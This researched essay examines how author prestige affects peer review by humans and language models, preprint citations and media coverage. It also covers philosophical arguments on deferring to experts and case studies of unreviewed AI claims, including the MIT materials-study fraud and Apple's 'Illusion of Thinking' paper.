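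Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that area chairs may be using a prestigious name as a clue to quality. This kind of test can't show that the clue is accurate, but double-blind review is meant to prevent area chairs from using it either way.

Even the 3.4-point gap is small beside the 23% of papers on which the two NeurIPS committees disagreed in 2021.

### Do AI reviewers favour famous authors too?

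*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* reports an anonymous survey of ICML 2026 reviewers in which 22.5% of respondents who were banned from using language models said they had used one anyway. If the models favour famous authors, that bias could affect even conferences that ban their use. ICML had randomly assigned some reviewers to its strict or its flexible AI policy, and the policy made almost no difference to scores or decisions. But that result covers papers as a whole, and a bias that helps some authors and hurts others could leave the averages unchanged.

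Researchers can submit the same paper to a language model repeatedly and change only the author. Zhao and colleagues did this with 600 ICLR submissions and five models from Anthropic and OpenAI, describing the author as a little-known researcher, a mid-career one, or a senior one with more than 100,000 citations. Four of the five models, including Claude Opus 5 but not GPT-5.6 Sol, scored the senior author's version 0.2 to 0.6 points higher than the little-known author's.

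These numbers aren't directly comparable with the 0.06 to 0.19 points for human reviewers, who usually had to come across the name themselves and never saw such a blunt description. The paper also gives two averages, 0.32 and 0.18 points, for what seems to be the same set-up, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

*Justice in Judgment* (2025) reports that language models gave higher ratings to papers from high-status institutions, senior researchers and authors with long publication records. Sometimes the higher rating turned a rejection into an acceptance. Even when the final ratings looked neutral, the probabilities the models assigned to each possible rating could still show a preference.

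Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, ran a larger test outside machine learning. They collected 402,500 responses from GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, about ten papers from the journal *PNAS*. They attributed the papers to invented authors at Harvard, Stanford or one of two little-known public universities nearby. Papers from the little-known universities received lower quality scores in every field, though the effect on recommendations to reject was smaller and mostly fragile. The results are strong evidence of how this model treats these ten papers, but weaker evidence of how newer models behave.

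Howell's team also had to disguise the papers more heavily than they would have for a human reviewer. GPT-4o-mini could identify the real authors for six of the ten papers, although it had no internet access and *PNAS* had published them after its training data ended. It had learned the names from earlier preprints, working papers and press coverage. The model stopped recognising the papers only after the team changed their titles and abstracts.

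## Does prestige decide which preprints are read, cited and believed?

Conferences at least try to hide authors' names from reviewers, but anyone who opens a preprint sees them on the first page. In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton described a "Matthew effect" in science, named after the line in Matthew's gospel that those who have will be given more. Morgan, Economou and colleagues (2018) summarise the effect in *Prestige drives epistemic inequality in the diffusion of scientific ideas*, writing that well-known scientists get more credit than lesser-known ones for work of comparable quality. As in peer review, this is hard to test, because famous groups may simply do better work.

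A new preprint appears on arXiv's daily list. Someone with a large following may also post a link to it, the authors' employer may announce it, and a press office may pitch it to journalists. Fame can help with all of these except the daily list, which arXiv orders by time of arrival.

### First place on the daily list

arXiv's daily list of new papers is a good place to measure the effect of attention by itself. In the years that Haque and Ginsparg (2009) studied, the daily cut-off was 4 p.m. US Eastern time, and papers that arrived just after it went to the top of the next day's list. Each entry included the full abstract, so readers had to scroll to get past the second paper. Astrophysicists had noticed this, and they submitted five times as many papers in the ten minutes after the deadline as in any ten-minute period outside the half hour around the deadline.

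Authors who race for the top may do it with their best papers. Haque and Ginsparg therefore treated astrophysics papers from the first ten minutes as deliberate and those that came more than half an hour after the deadline as indifferent to position. They left out the ones in between. On quiet days some of the indifferent papers reached the top by accident. Using a similar split for two areas of particle physics, they compared papers from 2002 to 2004 in first place with papers further down:

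| arXiv section | Extra citations, all papers in first place | Extra citations, accidental first place | Extra early downloads, all | Extra early downloads, accidental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | 83% | 44% | 82% | 53% |
| High-energy physics, theory | 50% | 38% | 61% | 44% |
| High-energy physics, phenomenology | 100% | 71% | 58% | 46% |

These are differences between medians, in citations collected over at least three and a half years. Authors were evidently good at judging which of their papers would be cited, since the deliberate astrophysics papers had a median of 20 citations and the indifferent ones 9. But the accidental papers gained too, and there is no obvious reason to expect them to be better than the rest. Only 147 astrophysics papers were in first place by accident, so the 44% is imprecise. Still, this is unusually clean evidence that one day of extra attention can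 affect a paper's citations for years.

The advantage of appearing near the top of arXiv's list may not transfer to AI. A follow-up, *Last but not Least* (2010), found that papers near the end of the list also gained readers and citations, and that about 85% of computer science readers on arXiv's website were viewing the list in reverse order. The AI list is also much longer. The astrophysics list averaged 30 papers a day, while Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, collected 44,832 papers from arXiv's artificial intelligence section for 2025, or more than 170 per weekday. Few people can read that many abstracts, so many researchers let someone else choose which papers they read.

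### Accounts that pick papers

Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, looked for accounts on X that regularly shared other people's new arXiv papers with a large audience. Only two accounts, those of AK and Aran Komatsuzaki, met their criteria. AK had shared 9,171 papers in just under five years, about five a day. Half of the papers the two accounts shared had been on arXiv for less than 24 hours.

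Weissburg's team paired each shared paper with an unshared one from the same venue and year, on a similar topic, with a similar number of authors and similarly cited ones. The papers AK shared had a median of 24 citations, compared with 14 for their matches. For Komatsuzaki it was 31 against 12. (The paper's abstract describes this as "2-3 times higher", but AK's ratio is 1.7.)

The accounts might choose better papers. To check, the team compared conference review scores for the 939 pairs that had them and found no significant difference. This is limited evidence against that explanation, because review scores barely predicted citations among the papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2014.

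The team then used Elazar and colleagues' method for studying early posting, subtracting the shared papers' advantage in review scores from their advantage in citations. Before this correction, shared papers were 19 percentage points more likely to be in the better-cited half and 9 points more likely to be in the top tenth. The effects were smaller after the correction but still above zero. If hidden quality affects citations more than review scores, some of the remaining effect still comes from quality.

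The matching also took account of the authors' citations but not their employers. If the accounts favour papers from large AI companies, the comparison counts any effect of the company's computing power and publicity as an effect of the post. Both accounts did share mostly papers with US affiliations, though the team could not find affiliations for many authors.

Randomised trials avoid these problems because the papers that get a post are chosen at random. Weissburg and colleagues cite two such trials, both outside AI, that found no significant effect on citations. They note that the two accounts they studied have far more followers than those in earlier research. I think the largest accounts probably do raise citations, but by less than the raw gap of 24 to 14.

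### Companies and the most-cited papers

Company papers are over-represented among the most cited. Zhang, Kostikova and colleagues (2023) ranked AI papers posted on arXiv from January to September 2023 by how far their citations exceeded the average for papers posted the same week. With credit for each paper divided among its institutions, companies accounted for 7.5% of the top 9,000 papers and 45% of the top 40. GPT-4's technical report ranked first, followed by Meta's reports on two versions of its Llama model.

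The sixfold gap is probably an overestimate. Maganur and Kejriwal classified 2023 papers from arXiv's artificial intelligence section, and company staff alone wrote 8% of those with known affiliations. Including work with universities, companies contributed to roughly a third of the section's papers. They contributed to 29 of Zhang's top 40, or 73%, about twice their share of the section. The two samples cover different sections of arXiv, so this is only a rough check.

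Companies' share of the output had barely changed by 2025. They were involved in 35% of the papers that Maganur and Kejriwal could classify. More than a third of the year's papers had no clear affiliation, but the researchers checked 50 of these by hand and found a similar proportion (38%). These figures count papers, not citations, so they can't show whether companies still dominate the most-cited papers. But companies make most of the models that people write papers about. According to the United Nations University (UNU), industry produced more than 90% of notable AI models in 2025.

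Zhang's top 40 included 11 technical reports, most of them introducing a model. Anyone who builds on Llama or tests GPT-4 will normally cite the model's report, whatever they think of the company. These citations show that people use the model, and an equally good one from an unknown laboratory would probably have received them too, though few unknown laboratories could have paid for the training.

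Older data also suggest that fame alone is a poor explanation. Färber and Tampakis (2023), in *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications*, compared AI papers published in journals and at conferences from 2012 onwards. Papers written only by company researchers averaged 83.6 citations, almost five times as many as papers written only at universities. Three of their other results help to narrow down the cause:

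- In 2012 the two groups had nearly the same average. The gap opened in 2013 and peaked for papers from 2015, when company papers averaged about 300 citations and university papers 21. Google was already famous in 2012.
- In electrical engineering, company papers had slightly fewer citations on average than university papers (7.4 against 8.3).
- Without Google, the company average in AI fell to 41.3. Without the three companies that produced the most AI research, it fell to 24.3, compared with 17.2 for universities.

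The timing fits the rise of deep learning, which rewarded large datasets and computing power, better than it fits a general respect for company names. But a few companies also became famous for AI in those years, so the data can't separate the two explanations.

Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, studied funding rather than authorship in 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. They identified funders mainly from the acknowledgements. Company employees often have no outside funder to acknowledge, so some of the "unfunded" papers probably came from companies, which would make the 12% and the 2% harder to compare. Companies may also choose to fund groups that were already doing well.

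Researchers also cite papers they dispute, so a citation doesn't always indicate belief. The closest evidence on belief is the finance trial, in which Vernon Smith's name made reviewers more willing to accept a paper's conclusions.

### What journalists cover

News coverage favours prestigious universities more than citations do. Yang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication*, matched 20.9 million journal articles from 2012 to 2019, in all fields, with mentions in more than 4,300 news outlets and on Twitter, now X. The outlets covered only 3.3% of the articles. This is how much the top 50 universities received:

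| | Share going to the top 50 universities |
|---|---|
| Articles published | 21.3% |
| Citations | 31.3% |
| Coverage on Twitter | 30.5% |
| Coverage in mainstream media | 42.7% |

A university's rank still predicted coverage after Yang's team controlled for each paper's citations and novelty, which they measured by how unusual its combination of earlier work was. So journalists were not just covering the papers that other scientists found most useful. The team didn't establish why. Reporters may trust famous universities, or those universities may have larger press offices that send out more stories. In the second case, prestige would affect coverage through money, and a reporter who had never heard of the university might write the same article.

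These were journal articles published before the boom in language models. For AI, Färber and Tampakis used an online attention score that combines news stories, blogs, social media posts and policy documents. Company papers averaged 28.6 and university papers 12.0, but the median was 3 for both, so the difference came from a small number of high-scoring papers. Only 294 company papers had a score. Because the score combines its sources, it can't show whether officials and reporters respond to a company's name in the same way. Companies can also reach officials and reporters directly, through their own announcements and by citing their own preprints in comments to regulators.

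### Ideas from prestigious departments

Ideas also spread when researchers move between universities. Morgan and colleagues studied hiring at all 205 computer science departments in the United States and Canada that award doctorates. They measured a department's prestige by its success in placing its graduates as professors elsewhere. Eighteen departments had trained half the professors.

The team first checked whether new professors bring research topics with them. For five topics, they found 241 cases in which a department took up the subject, and in 88 of these it had hired someone who already worked on it. They compared this with the share expected if paper titles were shuffled at random among professors. For four of the topics, including quantum computing, the share was higher than chance would predict. For deep learning it was 35%, against an expected 34%. Interest in deep learning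 was so widespread that departments may not have needed to hire anyone to take it up.

The paper's best-known finding, that ideas from prestigious departments spread further than equally good ideas from elsewhere, comes from a simulation. In the model, an idea starts at one department and has a fixed chance, representing its quality, of passing along each hiring link to another. If that chance is 10%, a department with 40 graduates teaching elsewhere has a 99% chance of passing the idea to at least one other department (1 − 0.9^40), while one with two graduates has a 19% chance. For a better idea with a 50% chance per link, the smaller department's chance rises to 75%. In the simulation, prestige therefore helps weak ideas most, and very good ideas spread widely from almost anywhere.

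In this model, a Matthew effect can arise even if nobody is impressed by a name, because well-connected departments have more chances to be heard. The model doesn't show how large the effect is, since it assumes that quality is unrelated to prestige. Preprints could weaken the effect by letting anyone read work from a small department. But when Morgan's team added random jumps between unconnected departments, to represent reading, conferences and social media, the least prestigious departments gained only a little and the most prestigious kept most of their lead.

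### Are citations more unequal among preprints?

Miura and Sakata (2025), in *From Rapid Release to Reinforced Elite*, found that citations were spread less evenly among preprints than among journal articles in every field they compared, including computer science. They matched each section of arXiv and bioRxiv with ten journals of similar subject, age and average citations. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every paper has the same number of citations and approaches 1 when one paper has them all. If open posting did level the field, citations should be spread at least as evenly among preprints as among journal articles.

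In one version of the Matthew effect, papers with many citations attract more because people keep coming across them. Miura and Sakata found that this effect was no stronger for preprints than for journal articles, and too weak to produce the citation inequality they measured. They also compared researchers who are highly cited in journals with average researchers, and found that the ratio between the two groups' citations per paper was larger for preprints than for journal articles. They concluded that author prestige plays a substantial part in how preprints are cited.

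The inequality may have other causes. Journals reject their weakest submissions while preprint servers accept nearly everything, so preprints probably vary more in quality, and that alone would spread their citations less evenly. The preprint sections are also far larger than the journals. The computer science comparison set 116,555 preprints against journals averaging about 1,350 articles, and Miura and Sakata acknowledge that readers can't give attention to so many papers. They also left out conferences, where most important AI papers end up.

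Their own explanation is caution. They suggest that a researcher without time to check a paper will hesitate more over a preprint by an unknown author than over a journal article by the same person, because no reviewer has looked at the preprint. They didn't test this directly, but if they are right, readers rely on authors' names most when nobody has reviewed the work.

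## When is it reasonable to trust a paper because of who wrote it?

When nobody has reviewed a paper, it may be reasonable to rely on the author's name. Philosophers have long debated when a person should believe an expert whose work they can't assess. Their usual examples are doctors, physicists and expert witnesses, but most of the arguments also apply to preprints.

### Nobody can check everything

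In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists things he believes without having the evidence himself, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. He argues that a person has good reason to believe a claim if they have good reason to think that someone else has good reason to believe it. A patient who can't follow a heart study can still reasonably believe a cardiologist who can. Hardwig also argues that people who insisted on working everything out for themselves would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

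Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors, whose team went through about 2.5 million photographs to find 47 events. Many of the authors wouldn't have known how their colleagues arrived at a particular number in the paper.

Hardwig also sets limits on trust. A chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence, and a layperson may refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is protecting colleagues. He thinks such suspicions matter less among experts, because they can test each other's arguments and a biased colleague will be "found out".

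That reassurance is weak when a company studies its own closed model. Outside researchers usually can't inspect the training data or repeat the training, so even experts can't check the results much better than laypeople can. The company's access is probably the best reason to trust its paper, since nobody else has comparable evidence. But that exclusive access also makes the company's reputation a weaker reason for trust, because the risk of losing a reputation only makes authors careful if someone can expose their mistakes. A company's name also doesn't prove that the authors had special access. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, which covers AI policy, reports that some company employees have little more access to models than academics do.

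### What a non-expert can go on

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice could choose between two experts who disagree. He considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and ratings, interests and biases, and track records.

A famous affiliation shows that an institution once judged the researcher to be good, which is only indirect evidence about any particular result. Papers from prestigious institutions scored somewhat higher at ICLR 2026 even when no preprint had revealed the authors, so affiliation does tell readers a little about quality, at least as reviewers judge it.

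Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, although it isn't obvious how a novice could judge one. He answers that some expert claims become easy to check later. In 2000, ordinary people couldn't work out whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see. Someone who is repeatedly right about such things earns trust even from people who can't follow the calculations. An AI lab can also earn trust this way, for example if outsiders test a model after its release and get the scores the lab reported. But claims about the long-term risks of AI may not become checkable in time to help.

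A novice can also learn something from watching experts argue. If one answers every objection and the other answers none, the first probably knows more, though Goldman warns that a polished debater can give the same impression.

To show how much interests can matter, Goldman cites a comparison of economic analyses of new cancer drugs. Only 5% of the studies sponsored by drug companies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 38% of those sponsored by non-profit organisations. Suppose half the drugs in each group deserved a favourable conclusion. Even if the company studies favoured every deserving drug, they must also have favoured 90% of the undeserving ones to be favourable 95% of the time overall. A favourable conclusion would then be at most 1.1 times as likely for a deserving drug as for an undeserving one in company studies, and at most 4.2 times as likely in non-profit studies.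 This is a rough illustration, since companies may avoid funding studies of drugs they expect to do badly.

An AI company's report that its model failed a safety test should usually count for more than a report that the model passed, because the company has less to gain from reporting a failure. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that there was "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. But unfavourable findings aren't always against a company's interest. The Transformer article argues that companies also use warnings about dangerous AI to present themselves as the responsible developers.

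### Endorsements that add nothing

It is tempting to trust a preprint more as more experts praise it. Goldman shows why this can be a mistake. Suppose that expert X believes a claim, and the reader then learns that expert Y agrees. The extra weight that Y adds is

(chance that Y agrees with X if the claim is true) ÷ (chance that Y agrees with X if the claim is false).

If Y believes whatever X believes, Y will agree whether X is right or wrong, so Y's agreement adds no evidence that X is right. The same is true if Y follows X only 80% of the time, as long as that rate is the same whether X is right or wrong. Y's agreement is useful only if Y had some chance of noticing a mistake that X had missed, for example by running a separate experiment or looking for flaws in X's reasoning. Prominent economists praised an MIT preprint on AI in materials science without checking its data, so their praise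 gave readers little extra evidence that its findings were correct.

Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that Goldman's principle is not true in general. It could fail, for example, if followers are good at choosing whom to follow. If a researcher who has worked with dozens of labs trusts one of them, that trust is some evidence about the lab, even if the researcher hasn't seen the data behind its latest paper. But a reader who has already credited the lab for its reputation would be counting much of that evidence twice.

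### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a reader thinks a claim in a new preprint has a 60% chance of being true. The odds are then 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5. To update the odds on new evidence, the reader multiplies them by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

The preprint comes from a respected lab, and the reader gives this evidence a likelihood ratio of 1.5. This would be right if, say, such labs made 30% of the true claims of this kind and 20% of the false ones. Two well-known researchers then endorse the paper, and the reader gives each endorsement a ratio of 2. Finally, another team tries and fails to replicate the result. The reader gives this failure a ratio of 0.1, meaning that it is ten times as likely if the claim is false.

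| What the reader counts in the claim's favour | Odds | Probability | Probability after the failed replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the starting belief | 1.5 | 60% | 13% |
| The affiliation | 2.25 | 69% | 18% |
| The affiliation and one endorsement | 4.5 | 82% | 31% |
| The affiliation and two endorsements | 9 | 90% | 47% |

If the endorsers worked from separate evidence, 90% is correct. If both relied on the same data and neither had seen it, the reader should stay near 69%. If one had reanalysed the data and the other trusted the first, 82% is correct.

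Wrongly counting both endorsements misleads readers more after the failed replication. They would still give the claim an almost 50% chance of being true, when the right figure is 18%. The affiliation does much less damage, since it accounts for only five percentage points of that 18%. It would take six independent pieces of evidence as strong as the affiliation to cancel out the one failed replication.

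A weaker replication would change the reader's estimate less. The AI agents in the *RECLAIM* tests, for instance, could fail because they ran out of time. If a team fails to reproduce half of all true results and every false one, its failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 and lowers the probability that the result is true from 69% only to 53%.

### When a whole field trusts the same people

Trust that is reasonable for each reader can still lead a community to the wrong conclusion. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, gives an example in which people take turns guessing whether a bag contains more red or blue marbles. Each person privately draws three marbles and announces a guess. Suppose you are fourth, you draw two blue and one red, and the first three people have all said red. The first person must have drawn at least two reds, so your two draws together are evenly split or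 favour red. The next two guesses add a little more weight to red. So you say red too, and everyone after you reasons the same way, even if most of the marbles are blue. Everyone has been rational, but the group has stopped using its members' private evidence.

In other models Zollman reviews, people repeatedly average their opinions with those of their contacts, so the best-connected people have the most influence. The group does best when the most reliable people have the most connections, or when everyone has the same number if all are equally reliable. Prestige therefore helps a field if it tracks reliability, and hurts if it comes mostly from money or publicity. In two experiments with people, the group's estimate shifted towards the first guesses of the better-connected participants.

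Sharing real data can also lead researchers to the wrong conclusion. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* gives the example of four medical researchers who put the chances that a new treatment is better than the old one at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Only the two optimists try it, and although it is better, both get mildly discouraging results. Once all four have seen these results, their estimates fall to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%, and nobody tests the treatment again. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her estimate would have fallen only to about 56%, and she would have kept testing. In computer simulations, groups that shared less found the better option more often but took longer.

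This is a weak argument against posting preprints quickly. Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner reran the simulations for *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2016) and found that the advantage of sharing less depended on very hard problems, with few researchers, small samples and options that were almost equally good. In Zollman's version, the better option succeeded 50.1% of the time and the other 50%. With six researchers, raising 50.1% to 51% cut the advantage to about two percentage points, and it disappeared at 53%. Rosenstock and colleagues call reduced communication a "robustly poor recommendation". Across models, it is still valuable for some people to keep pursuing other views for a while. A field can share everything and still get this benefit if some researchers keep testing claims that the best-known labs consider settled.

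### Deference among AI safety researchers

AI safety is a small field in which many people share friends, employers and funders. Much of the money comes from donors connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. Transformer argues that this closeness speeds up collaboration but encourages groupthink. The article discloses that Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, is one of the largest of these donors.

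Joey (2022) argues in *Deference Culture in EA*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that people should defer less as they learn more. Someone who has never looked under a car's hood should trust the mechanic, but someone who has spent thousands of hours on engines has less reason to. By this reasoning, a machine learning researcher could reasonably give a famous name on a paper less weight than an official with an hour to spare would. Joey adds that deference makes more sense on factual questions than on value judgements, such as how to weigh extra income against lives saved.

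Commenters on the post disagree about how much people should defer. Stefan Schubert thinks many effective altruists defer too little, because people generally give their own beliefs too much weight. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, would like them to defer less, and says over-deference about when AI will reach human level has frustrated him. He also suspects that effective altruists are more open than other groups about whom they defer to.

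A commenter called Emrik argues against giving everyone's opinion equal weight. Suppose you and a colleague both start with odds of 1 to 6 on a claim. Your evidence raises your odds to 2 to 1, or 67%, and your colleague's separate evidence raises theirs to 1 to 2, or 33%. Your colleague's evidence multiplied their odds by three, so it should do the same to yours, taking you to 6 to 1, or 86%. Giving both opinions equal weight would instead lower your odds. This method works only if you know your colleague's starting odds and that their evidence is separate from yours.

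*When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* argues that people should name the sources behind their forecasts. Buck (2020), in *Some thoughts on deference and inside-view models*, recommends keeping track of which steps in an argument you are taking on faith. A policy analyst could do this for a preprint by noting which claims they have checked and which rest on the authors' reputation.

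*On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) applies the track-record test to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI. Garfinkel accepts that newcomers can reasonably defer to people they respect, and that Yudkowsky's arguments deserve attention. But he thinks Yudkowsky's forecasting record is mixed at best, citing among other things Yudkowsky's early prediction that his own team would be able to develop human-level AI before 2010. Checking a record is better than relying on fame. However, a few selected predictions can make almost any forecaster look bad, so a fair test would need to count every prediction, including those that came true.

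### When the shortcut is sound

A name should raise a reader's confidence in a claim only if the authors would be more likely to publish that claim if it were true than if it were false. This depends partly on whether they have been right about similar claims before. A company that has reported its models' test scores accurately has earned trust on test scores, but not necessarily on how AI will affect employment. It also depends on how likely the authors would have been to publish the opposite result. If they would probably have withheld an unflattering finding, a flattering one is weak evidence. Trust is safer when outsiders could discover a mistake, because authors then have more reason to avoid one. Endorsements justify more trust only when the endorsers have looked at evidence of their own.

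Even when all of this holds, the name should soon stop mattering if other evidence arrives. In the invented example, a reader who gives the lab's name a ratio of 1.5 starts at 69%, and one who ignores it starts at 60%. If a careful replication succeeds, with a ratio of 5, they move to 92% and 88%, and a second success takes them to about 98% and 97%. If the replication fails instead, they fall to 18% and 13%, and a second failure leaves both at around 2%.

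If only the company can test a result, that evidence may never come. Outsiders then still have to rely largely on the name, which in this example justifies 69% confidence, however many people repeat the claim.

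## What happened when prominent unreviewed AI claims were tested?

Outsiders, and sometimes the authors, have re-examined several famous AI claims that reached the public before formal review. The five cases below date from 2024 and 2025. Because they include only famous claims with recorded outcomes, the share that failed isn't an estimate of how often unreviewed AI papers fail. Estimating that would require testing a random sample of papers.

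### The materials study that MIT disowned

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a second-year doctoral student in economics at MIT, released *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. The paper described a large US company that had given 1,018 scientists, in random order, an AI tool for designing new materials. It reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, which led to 39% more patent filings and 17% more product innovation. The best researchers reportedly nearly doubled their output, while the bottom third gained little. The paper also reported that 82% of the scientists said they were less satisfied with their work.

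The paper's author was unknown, but two prominent MIT professors praised it. Daron Acemoglu, a 2024 Nobel laureate in economics, called it "fantastic", and the labour economist David Autor said he was "floored". Both appear in its acknowledgements. In *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*, a Wall Street Journal investigation from November 2025, Dugan and Lahart suggest that the paper also appealed because its results looked like the messy findings of a real experiment. The results fitted neither Autor's hope that AI could narrow gaps between workers nor Acemoglu's doubt that it would make them much more productive.

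MIT's later statement dates the arXiv posting to November 2024, but arXiv's own record gives 24 December. In November, the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2024) posted the paper's abstract, Toner-Rodgers presented the work at a National Bureau of Economic Research seminar, and a witness cited it in testimony to Congress. Stricter screening by arXiv would therefore not have kept the paper from reaching Congress.

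Around the end of 2024 the paper reached Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who had led machine learning teams at Amazon. Elkan had some knowledge of the industry but no access to the data. He thought the tool sounded too good for its supposed date of 2022. He knew of only two US materials companies with that many scientists, 3M and Corning, and couldn't see why either would keep such a success secret. On 5 January 2025 he emailed Acemoglu and Autor.

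The two professors could not resolve his questions, according to Futurism, and in February they took the case to MIT's committee on discipline. On 16 May MIT published *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), stating that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Acemoglu and Autor added that nobody should rely on the findings in academic or public discussion. Toner-Rodgers had left MIT by then.

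The arXiv version was 12 days old when Elkan raised his doubts, and the public heard about them 131 days later.

### Was the whole study invented?

MIT has not published its review's findings, citing student privacy law, but the evidence that Dugan and Lahart collected is damning. Corning and 3M each told them it had not run the experiment or shared data with Toner-Rodgers. On 31 January 2025, Corning had filed a complaint with the World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency, about the web address corningresearch.com, which the agency found Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered. Anyone who controlled that address could have sent emails that seemed to come from Corning.

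Two early drafts also give different figures. The April 2024 draft reported 421 teams of scientists and attributed more than three-quarters of idea generation to AI. The September draft reported 221 teams and put AI's share at 57%. If the number of scientists stayed at 1,018, the average team size rose from 2.4 to 4.6 between drafts, even though the experiment was supposedly already over.

In a WhatsApp message to fellow students that May, Toner-Rodgers said the data were real and that he had faked only the agreement to use them, after the company wanted to pull out. The denials from both companies make his account hard to believe.

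Specialists could see warning signs in the paper itself. In The BS Detector's *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, the materials scientist Ben Shindel points out that very few companies do so much materials research spread so evenly across fields as different as metal alloys and biomaterials. Nearly every measure gave a clean, statistically significant result, which is rare in a real trial of anything complicated. The paper also measured how closely new crystal structures resembled old ones. That is hard even for specialists, and Toner-Rodgers, an economics student, gave almost no details of how he had done it.

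Shindel admits that he didn't open the paper when he first saw the press coverage, because the results sounded reasonable. An economist who commented on his post had skimmed the paper and noticed that the company had too many researchers and that the paper contained too much work for one author, but he kept those doubts to himself. Most of the paper's early readers were probably economists, who were not well equipped to spot its weakest parts.

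### Who relied on it while MIT investigated

MIT kept its review confidential, which protected a student who might have been innocent but also let people keep using the paper. The Atlantic released a podcast episode about it nine days after Elkan's email. On 5 March Toner-Rodgers presented the work at a Materials Research Society workshop. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists a European Central Bank publication of 1 April among those that cited the paper.

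On 27 March 2025, the Congressional Research Service, which writes briefings for members of Congress, cited Toner-Rodgers's paper in *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work*. The briefing summarised three studies in which a company gave some workers an AI tool before others. In the studies of software developers and customer service agents, the tool helped less experienced workers most. In Toner-Rodgers's study, it helped those who were already the most productive. The Service attributed this contrast, which probably never existed, to differences between the tools. It did not mention whether any of the studies had passed peer review, and its link to Toner-Rodgers's paper led to the author's personal website.

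The Congressional Research Service responded quickly to MIT's statement of 16 May. Its revised version bears the same date, although the file is stamped 20 May. The new version drops the study, with a note that an earlier version included it. It keeps a sentence about how much remains unknown about which workers AI will affect most, though that sentence made more sense when the studies disagreed.

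Others left their work up with a warning. Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025), published on 30 April, devoted a section to the study. On 19 May the editors put an asterisk beside each passage that depended on it. The asterisks also mark remarks by two scientists, one of whom had suggested that the researchers in the study were unhappy because they had lost their autonomy. Her explanation may be right about other workplaces, but the finding she was explaining probably wasn't based on any data.

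By May, academic papers had already cited the study dozens of times. Nobody seems to have counted how many have cited it since, or how many of those treat it as sound.

### Why arXiv didn't remove it at once

MIT believed that only a paper's authors could ask arXiv to withdraw it. It had told Toner-Rodgers to make the request, but he had not done so by 16 May. MIT therefore wrote to arXiv, asking it to mark the paper as withdrawn and arguing that the posting might break arXiv's code of conduct.

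Leaving withdrawal to authors helps prevent a university or company from suppressing a paper that embarrasses it, but the rule works badly when the author is at fault. arXiv was eventually able to remove the paper without the author withdrawing it, even though MIT had no standard way to request this. An editor's note on The Atlantic's *The Scientist vs. the Machine* (2025) gives arXiv's reasons as "concerns about the validity of the data and incomplete Institutional Review Board requirements". (An institutional review board approves research on human subjects.)

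Journal review might not have stopped the paper either. Toner-Rodgers had submitted it to *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, one of the top journals in the field, and his website said the editors had invited him to revise and resubmit it. He is not a reliable source, but if this is true, the reviewers had seen the paper and not rejected it. Shindel thinks it would have passed review if it had been less famous, because the clearest signs of fraud were in the materials science, which an economics journal might not check.

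### Apple's "The Illusion of Thinking"

A dispute in June 2025 was over how to interpret real experiments. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. All the researchers were at Apple, the first author as an intern. The Guardian and The Wall Street Journal covered the paper, and some critics of AI took it as proof that the models couldn't reason at all.

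Shojaee and colleagues used puzzles because they could increase the difficulty one step at a time and check every move by computer. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks has 2^n − 1 moves, so five disks take 31 moves and eight take 255. Each model got 25 attempts at each size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, was almost perfect with five disks and began to fail at around eight. Every model's accuracy eventually fell to nearly zero, even when the prompt included the full method for solving the puzzle. The team wrote that current approaches might be meeting "fundamental barriers" to general reasoning.

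*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply out by 10 June, made one objection that nobody could answer. Apple's team had included unsolvable cases of a second puzzle, River Crossing, and scored the models as failing them. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat without leaving any actor beside someone else's agent. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people.

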